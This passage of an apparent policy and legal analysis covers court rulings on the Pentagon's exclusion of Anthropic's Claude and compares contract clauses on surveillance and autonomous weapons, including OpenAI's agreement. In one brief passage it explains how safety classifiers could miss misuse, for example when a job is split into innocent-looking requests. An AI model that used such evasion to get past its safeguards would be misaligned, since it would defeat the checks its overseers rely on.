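Hegseth had also acted against Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under that law. On 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, it upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

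The case depended largely on the meaning of two verbs, "manipulate" and "deny". The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other effects. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

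These definitions are broad. Suppose a company sells the army satellite phones that cannot call certain countries, and explains the limit on the first page of the manual. It has skilfully arranged the phone so as to decline to allow some calls. On the majority's reading, the company could be a supply chain risk if the secretary thought the blocked calls mattered to national security.

Claude Gov seems to fit less well than the phone, because Anthropic's limits were in the contract, not the product. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had made the same point at the hearing on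 19 May, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today".

Katsas was right that an installed model soon becomes obsolete. Anthropic may have no control over the version of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it decides what the next one will be like, and the Pentagon will want it. Still, that influence is weak evidence of a security risk. Anthropic had made Claude Gov less likely than the commercial version to refuse military requests, so its record with the Pentagon gave little reason to expect new refusals. The department could also test each new version before deciding whether to install it.

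The reasoning also seems to apply to suppliers the Pentagon prefers. OpenAI kept the right to build in technical guardrails, and a guardrail that makes a model refuse a request "denies" a function more literally than a written promise does. The secretary could decide that OpenAI's guardrails pose no serious risk, and a court would probably accept that, but the law would then protect OpenAI only as long as the secretary was satisfied with the company.

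The majority deferred to Hegseth on how far to go. Anthropic had argued that he ignored milder measures, but the court answered that he had wanted "a clean break" and did not have to study every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. The majority had a practical point, because the Pentagon had got Claude mostly through other companies and could not remove it simply by cancelling its own agreement with Anthropic. But Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the handover, which might have dealt with the same problem with much less damage to the company's reputation.

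The majority held that any mistake in giving Anthropic notice had done no harm. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. Since Anthropic had made its case and lost, the court thought an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. It also held that the need to act quickly justified acting first and hearing the company afterwards. The urgency looks doubtful, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove a product it had described as an unacceptable threat.

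The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but he saw no causal link between them. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes him at length. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the talks continued after Amodei published his essay in January. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic had finally refused the clause. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government acted lawfully.

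### Judge Henderson's dissent

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Henderson calling the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at a hearing in May. At the same hearing, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

In her dissent she argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it. Congress listed it after sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, so she read it as covering only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A supplier that states its restrictions in the contract is not deceiving anyone. She described Anthropic's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked, which she thought the law was never meant to cover. She would have ruled for Anthropic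 on this ground alone, so she did not address the free speech question.

The text partly supports the majority. Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item on the list, so it evidently knew how to require malice and did not do so for "manipulate". It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But a general phrase at the end of a list usually covers things of the same kind as the items before it, and under Henderson's reading Congress did not put ordinary control of a product next to sabotage and data theft. The majority's reading also makes "sabotage" almost unnecessary, since practically any sabotage would count as skilfully controlling a product.

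She also worried that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Normally, a supplier that insists on a use restriction risks losing the contract. Under the majority's reading, it also risks a public finding that its product is dangerous, which other customers may take seriously. After the announcements in February, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with questions and doubts.

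Anthropic's supporters have made the same points since. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, wrote that the ruling turned a protection against foreign spying into a possible means of coercing American suppliers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to different threats. Legislative history is weaker evidence than the text of a law, as Frazier acknowledged, but it is most useful when a word such as "manipulate" could reasonably mean two things.

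### How both rulings can stand

Two courts reached opposite results about the same company and the same memo within a month. On the meaning of "supply chain risk", they were interpreting different laws:

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| General verb at the end of the list | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Where Anthropic could challenge it | District court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
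| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the exclusion |

Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A company that openly restricts its product can "manipulate" it in the majority's broad sense without being an adversary who subverts it. So the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the law with the broader definition, even though Hegseth had no right to do so under the law with the narrower one.

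The disagreement about speech needs another explanation, because the First Amendment is the same in both courts. The courts differed partly because Lin was judging much broader measures. A wish to get Claude out of military systems could explain the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed, but could hardly explain an order to the Treasury or a ban on private business unconnected with defence. The government also had to prove in Lin's court that it would have acted regardless of Anthropic's speech, while Katsas emphasised Anthropic's duty to prove that its speech was the cause.

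The rest seems to be a real disagreement about the evidence. Katsas relied heavily on timing, but the timing fits both explanations. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both Anthropic's final refusal of the clause and its most prominent public criticism of the Pentagon, so the punishment a day later could have been for either. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for about two years without penalty, and its advocacy had also gone unpunished.

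The better evidence is what officials wrote at the time. In his post, Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and attacked Anthropic's rhetoric. In his memo, Michael listed the contract terms first and then wrote that the risk grew with the company's hostility in the press. This evidence supports both Lin's finding that speech was a substantial motive and Katsas's view that the contract was at the centre of the dispute. The extract in Reason discusses the post but not the memo's complaints about the company's hostility in the press, which are harder to dismiss as rhetoric because Michael gave them as reasons.

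The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin found no urgency that excused skipping it, while the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's need to move quickly. Neither court has to follow the other. If they still disagree after the appeals, the Supreme Court could settle the question.

### Appeals and use of Claude in December 2026

No court had reversed Lin's March injunction when The Next Web stated in July that an appeals court had done so. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. It did not ask for an emergency suspension, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin recorded this in her August order.

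The mistake probably comes from the D.C. Circuit's order of 8 April. Anthropic had asked that court to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case went on, and the judges refused. MeriTalk reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war. The order did not affect Lin's injunction, which concerned other measures.

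Several accounts at the time made the two cases easy to confuse. Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* described the decision as differing from another judge's ruling "on the same issues". Fox News reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "stay allowing the government to designate Anthropic". A stay is an order that suspends something, and the court had just declined to issue one. Readers of Blanche's post could easily have concluded that the court had suspended Lin's order.

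Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit is the most important step still pending. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's decision. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request a week later, as did former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

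The request was undecided when Morse wrote about it on 20 November, and apparently still undecided in early December. The August ruling in California can still be appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, predicts years of appeals in both cases.

For now, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling removes the wider penalties. Civilian agencies may use Claude again, and a company that sells boots to the army should be free to use it for its customers' emails. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to become a customer again, since both courts accept that the department can choose its suppliers.

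The Pentagon's own deadline for removing Claude passed in early September, 180 days after the order to its staff. Michael then expected to move the last of the classified work by the end of that month, but the department does not seem to have announced finishing.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic may also have been less complete than the designation suggests. In April Anthropic began offering Mythos, a newer model, to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on it. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos at around the same time, according to press reports cited by the district court. Hegseth had declared Anthropic's products a significant supply chain risk only about six weeks earlier.

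## Whether other wording could have settled it

The news site AIChief reports that Heck said in a sworn declaration that "very close" in Michael's email of 4 March referred to the two exceptions. If she was right, the two sides by then disagreed only about wording.

The clause could be written in broadly three ways. The contract could simply allow any lawful use. It could allow any lawful use and restate the laws and policies that already apply. Or it could allow any lawful use apart from some named exceptions, which is what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI signed a contract that mostly restated existing rules, and three days later added something close to a named exception.

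### The drafts of February and March

The Pentagon first asked for Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for defence users "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The later drafts were attempts to fit both positions into one document.

Michael wanted to agree on the principle before the wording. When he offered Anthropic one more chance on 4 February, he spoke of core principles "that would lead to legal language", according to the fuller quotation in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). Anthropic was willing to write the exceptions into a contract without first accepting his principle.

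Press accounts quote the Pentagon's drafts only in fragments. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic complained in late February that new language "framed as compromise" came with legalese that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards. The Atlantic, quoted in Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, cited phrases such as "as appropriate", which suggested that the terms could change with the administration's view of a situation.

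If the Pentagon had promised that an officer would approve each of Claude's targets "as appropriate", a commander in a fast-moving battle could decide that approval was not appropriate and skip it without breaking the promise. Michael had a fair reason for wanting this flexibility, since he thought nobody could foresee every emergency. But if the user decides when a limit applies, the supplier can hardly ever show that the user broke it.

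According to The Atlantic, the talks failed over bulk data collected from Americans. On the afternoon of Friday 27 February, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse this data, which could include people's search histories, movements, card payments and questions to chatbots. Anthropic's leaders said that was too much.

This account seems to reflect Anthropic's side, but it fits what Amodei had said in public about purchased records. It is harder to reconcile with Parnell's statement that the department had no interest in mass surveillance. One possible explanation is that the Pentagon did not consider analyzing lawfully acquired data to be surveillance. In that case, the two sides could have agreed to ban "mass surveillance" and still disagreed about the use that worried Amodei most, so a workable clause would have had to mention lawfully acquired data.

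### What OpenAI signed

Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) warned that OpenAI's proposals could meet the same resistance, because officials objected to private companies having so much influence over critical government work. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI that same day, 27 February.

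The company published the main terms a day later in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", and in line with operational requirements and established safety procedures. Several restrictions follow:

- The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
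- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions if the same rules require a person to approve them.
- Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.
- The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

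Most of these apparent restrictions depend on rules that already bind the Pentagon. The weapons term applies only where another rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. Under the surveillance term, officials could argue that purchased records are not "private information", because the Pentagon's own manual treats data that anyone can buy as publicly available. They could also argue that monitoring with a written purpose and a supervisor is not "unconstrained".

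After employees and users protested, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also understands this language to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI said the Pentagon had separately affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

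The amendment is a much better protection than the original. Taken literally, it is stricter than Anthropic's exception, because it is not limited to mass surveillance. A security officer who bought one American's location history to follow them would seem to break OpenAI's terms, whereas Anthropic objected only to mass surveillance. The amendment also explicitly covers the use of purchased data, and talks with Anthropic had reportedly collapsed over a similar use three days earlier.

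The weakest words in the new language are "intentionally" and "deliberately", which leave the same gap for worldwide datasets as "intentional" does in the Pentagon's manual. The new language also begins by saying that the ban is consistent with applicable laws, which a Pentagon lawyer might read to mean that it forbids only what those laws already forbid. But no law clearly forbids the purchases, so on that reading the words about commercial data would have almost no effect. A judge would probably look for a reading that gave them some.

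### Who decides, who enforces, and what happens if the law changes

The table compares the three designs, using OpenAI's original terms as the example of restated rules and Anthropic's two exceptions as the example of named ones.

| | Any lawful use alone | Existing rules restated | Named exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether a use is allowed | The Pentagon's lawyers | The Pentagon's lawyers | The Pentagon's lawyers, but legality does not excuse an excluded use |
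| What the supplier must show to prove a breach | That the use was illegal | That the use broke one of the restated rules | That the excluded use took place |
| What happens if the government loosens a rule | The Pentagon may do more | The Pentagon may do more, unless the contract fixes the old rule | The exceptions stay until both sides change them |
| Profiling a city from purchased data | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
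| Letting the model choose targets with no human decision | Allowed if it passes the Pentagon's reviews | Allowed if it passes the Pentagon's reviews | Forbidden, apart from any agreed exemption such as missile defence |

Under all three designs, the supplier's main remedy is to stop supplying. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. But a breach is harder to prove under some designs than others. To show that the Pentagon had used a model illegally, a supplier might have to argue about necessity or constitutional law based on classified facts. With a named exception, the supplier would only need to show what the Pentagon did, though the two sides could still argue about what counts as "mass" surveillance.

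OpenAI's explanation and its published text differ on what happens if the law changes. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so its models must meet current standards even if the government later weakens them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines that claim and emphasises the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law".

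Those words include no date, and "applicable law" would normally mean the law at the time of use. The published clause gives a date for one policy, the version of Directive 3000.09 from 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. So if Hegseth rewrote the directive to drop a requirement for human control, OpenAI could say that the old testing standards still applied, but would have a much weaker argument that the old limits on autonomy did. The names of the surveillance statutes include years, such as the FISA Act of 1978, but naming a law this way normally includes its later amendments.

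Two parties can agree that a rule will stay fixed for the length of their contract. For example, they could attach the 2023 directive and state that its requirements apply even if the Pentagon later adopts different ones. OpenAI's contract may include such language in a part the company has not published. This matters in practice because in June Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive.

Freezing a rule or naming an exception also has a democratic drawback. If Congress debated the analysis of purchased data and voted to allow it, Anthropic's exception would still forbid the Pentagon from using Claude for it. A clause that allowed any lawful use would permit it automatically. The clause would also become stricter if Congress tightened the law, so its defenders can say that it leaves the decision to Congress either way. But officials can also change many of the relevant rules without a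 vote.

### Two requests

The designs lead to different results in the example from the section on surveillance law, in which an analyst buys records covering a city's 500,000 phones to help protect a nearby base. The analyst wants a model to name the owners and describe their politics and friends. Under "any lawful use" alone, the request could go ahead if the Pentagon's lawyers accepted that it was necessary for the base's security.

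OpenAI's original terms would probably also allow the project, though the analyst might need to show a foreign intelligence purpose, such as looking for spies. The amendment of 2 March would forbid it, because describing every resident is deliberate monitoring and the analyst is using purchased information to do it. If the analyst worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the contract should not give them access to the model at all. Anthropic's exception would also forbid the project, because it covers bulk analysis of Americans' data.

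The weapons request comes from the headquarters that lets a model choose targets and sends the coordinates straight to drones, as described in the section on autonomous weapons. Under "any lawful use" alone, whether the request is allowed depends on the law of armed conflict and on whether senior officials approve the system. OpenAI's contract adds little, since its ban applies only where those same rules require human control. Anthropic's exception forbids the arrangement even if the officials approve it.

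OpenAI's amendment did not change the terms on weapons. By 2 March, the Pentagon had accepted firm language on surveillance from a supplier, but the published terms contain nothing as firm on weapons.

### The safeguards around OpenAI's clause

OpenAI relied on more than the wording to defend its agreement. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, and listed a third red line against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would supply the models only through the cloud, involve staff with security clearances, and keep full control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check requests or answers for signs of forbidden use).

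OpenAI also criticised other laboratories for weakening their technical guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies. This was a fairly accurate description of Anthropic's position. Fortune had reported in February that Anthropic also enforced its two restrictions through safeguards built into Claude, but the district court later found that the limits on defence work were purely contractual. Although Anthropic's restrictions were worded more clearly than those in OpenAI's original contract, OpenAI had a better chance of noticing a breach.

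The cloud argument is weaker than OpenAI made it sound. The company wrote that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, so a cloud service could not power them. That is a good point about a drone that has lost its radio link, but it does not apply to the headquarters in the example above, where a model in a data centre picks the targets and the drones only need coordinates.

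A classifier might catch that request, but it would not always have enough information. A list of coordinates looks much the same whether it is going to an officer for approval or directly to a drone. A request to match names to phone records may not reveal whether the records came from a warrant or a data broker. An office trying to avoid detection could also split the job into several innocent-looking requests. The safety staff could help by asking what a system was for, if they could see enough of it and had the authority to stop it.

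OpenAI says it can run and update its classifiers itself, which gives it more practical power over a request than Anthropic had over an installed copy of Claude Gov. Michael had called it a security risk that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour during an operation, but Anthropic had no way to do so. The Pentagon was apparently willing to let a supplier change the filters around a model if it trusted the supplier or thought the supplier had accepted the right principle.

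### The contracts The Intercept obtained

The contract papers The Intercept obtained confirm part of OpenAI's description. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government staff use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world. OpenAI had presented its engineers as part of its protection against misuse, but the contract language The Intercept quotes gives them the job of making the product work for the customer. They may notice problems while doing that job, but they are not independent inspectors. OpenAI said that separate safety researchers would also be involved.

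The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It might give OpenAI strong powers to inspect and refuse, or give the Pentagon control over the safeguards. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the contract supports OpenAI's claim to full discretion.

Two other documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. Even if so, the drafts suggest that somebody at the Pentagon saw refusals as something to negotiate away, though they would not be evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

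The papers for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This does not show that the companies gave up all oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments. Both companies had accepted the lawful-use term and later reached agreements for classified networks. The wording of those agreements is the main gap in any comparison of the four companies.

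OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said in a statement to The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's published red lines, including the one against directing autonomous weapons. Evans left out that the published clause forbids this only where some rule requires human control. OpenAI could reply that its safety stack enforces the broader promise, but then the protection depends on how OpenAI sets up its software, which the company could change without changing the contract.

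### "Safety theater"

In a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, within hours of the announcement of the OpenAI agreement, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on "safety theater". In a longer excerpt quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that Anthropic had kept to its red lines instead of colluding to produce something "for the benefit of employees". He swore that practically everyone at the Pentagon and Palantir, and Anthropic's own political consultants, had assumed that this was the problem Anthropic was trying to solve.

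He charged that the safeguards were meant to reassure staff who might protest, which they could do without stopping any harmful use. The original contract gives this claim some support, because its restrictions sound firm but mostly repeat existing rules. Altman himself described the deal as "definitely rushed".

But Amodei wrote the memo before OpenAI had published its terms and three days before the amendment on purchased data, so he cannot have been judging either. "Theater" also seems too strong for filters that can block a request, if they work as OpenAI says. The same accusation could also be made against Anthropic, whose employees had to take comfort in a usage policy even though the company could not monitor compliance. Anthropic would answer that it at least refused to sign when the wording no longer ruled out the uses it feared.

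OpenAI's agreement did not reassure all of its employees either. Ma reported that its head of robotics resigned, citing surveillance and lethal autonomy. At a staff meeting on 3 March, Altman told employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the Venezuela operation, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed. Techdirt considered the debate over contract language important but thought it obscured the larger problem that Hegseth would make the decisions about using the technology in military action.

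On individual operations, however, Altman's position was close to Amodei's, since Amodei had also said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon. The two companies differed on whether a supplier could exclude a whole category of lawful use in advance. That difference had narrowed on surveillance after the amendment of 2 March.

### Why a deal seemed close

Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of an agreement. Some government leaders also wanted Claude for warfare and cyber defence. They estimated that America was six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for national defence, and credited Anthropic with much of that lead. The New York Times' *How Talks Between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. Fell Apart* likewise reported that the two sides had been close, and blamed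 the breakdown on strong personalities, mutual dislike and a rival company.

A compromise might have looked like the OpenAI amendment, in which the Pentagon "understands" the limitation to prohibit monitoring with purchased data. Hegseth could therefore have presented that wording as the department's own reading of the law and said that he had conceded nothing beyond lawful use. Anthropic could have pointed to a written ban on the practice that worried it most. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

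Two days after the Pentagon accepted that wording from OpenAI, Michael told Amodei they were very close. The timing suggests that similar language may have been under discussion, but the court's ruling does not quote the draft that Michael seems to have attached to his email.

Axios nevertheless doubted that OpenAI's exact language would be enough, and thought this might be an insurmountable obstacle. Anthropic might have refused that language because, in the published texts, the word "deliberate" leaves room for bulk datasets that happen to include Americans, and the weapons term defers to Pentagon policy. Anthropic could probably have solved the surveillance problem with a sentence banning bulk analysis of Americans' data, however the Pentagon had obtained it. On weapons, the two sides could have banned attacks without a human decision, except for missile defence and similar uses, which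 Anthropic told Albergotti it had always offered to exempt.

Other obstacles had little to do with wording. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic agreed to any lawful use. Taken strictly, that condition rules out any exception, however well written. But Hegseth's department had just accepted limits from OpenAI framed in terms of lawful use, so his position may have been more flexible than the source suggested.

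By 6 March, Michael was also raising an objection that no contract clause could meet, because it came from his view of the people who trained Claude, not from limits on how the Pentagon could use it. According to Semafor, he said on the All-In podcast that if Claude had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's constitution, culture and people, he did not want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons for him, though Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets.

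Axios also described a possible deal in which Anthropic would accept terms on lawful use and donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Such a donation is unrelated to weapons or surveillance, so if people close to the talks thought it might help, they evidently believed that Hegseth needed a public sign of goodwill as well as better wording.

Other wording might well have settled the written disagreement over surveillance, because the Pentagon agreed in writing to a ban with OpenAI that named the disputed data. There is much less evidence that it could have done so for weapons, because no published contract shows the Pentagon accepting a limit beyond its own policy. Even the best wording would have come too late if Hegseth had already decided to make an example of Anthropic, as the district court concluded.

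### How far the clause has spread

In February the Pentagon was pressing all four companies to accept "all lawful purposes," even for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Three of them have since reached agreements for classified networks. About 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026), so most of it presumably now runs under some version of the clause.

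Hegseth's directive also covered every other supplier of AI services, but the department does not appear to have published how many contracts now include the clause. The term the Pentagon proposed for GenAI.mil would have extended to its contractors and their subcontractors, so one agreement could have given many other companies the same permission.

It is less clear whether these suppliers have the same terms. Michael said he needed the terms to match so that one model could replace another. OpenAI has its amendment and its safety stack, and the classified terms for Google and xAI are not public. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon would set up a working group with the leading laboratories and cloud companies to discuss privacy and new AI capabilities. The group could make the limits more uniform, but it would not by itself change any company's contract.

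The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed a similar term for civilian agencies, as Tillipman noted. That version could matter more for domestic surveillance than the Pentagon's does. Michael defended the Pentagon by saying it is not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, but a civilian clause could apply to both if they bought AI through the GSA. OpenAI's ban on using purchased data is in its Pentagon contract, so it would not bind Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the part of Homeland Security that defends buying phone location data.
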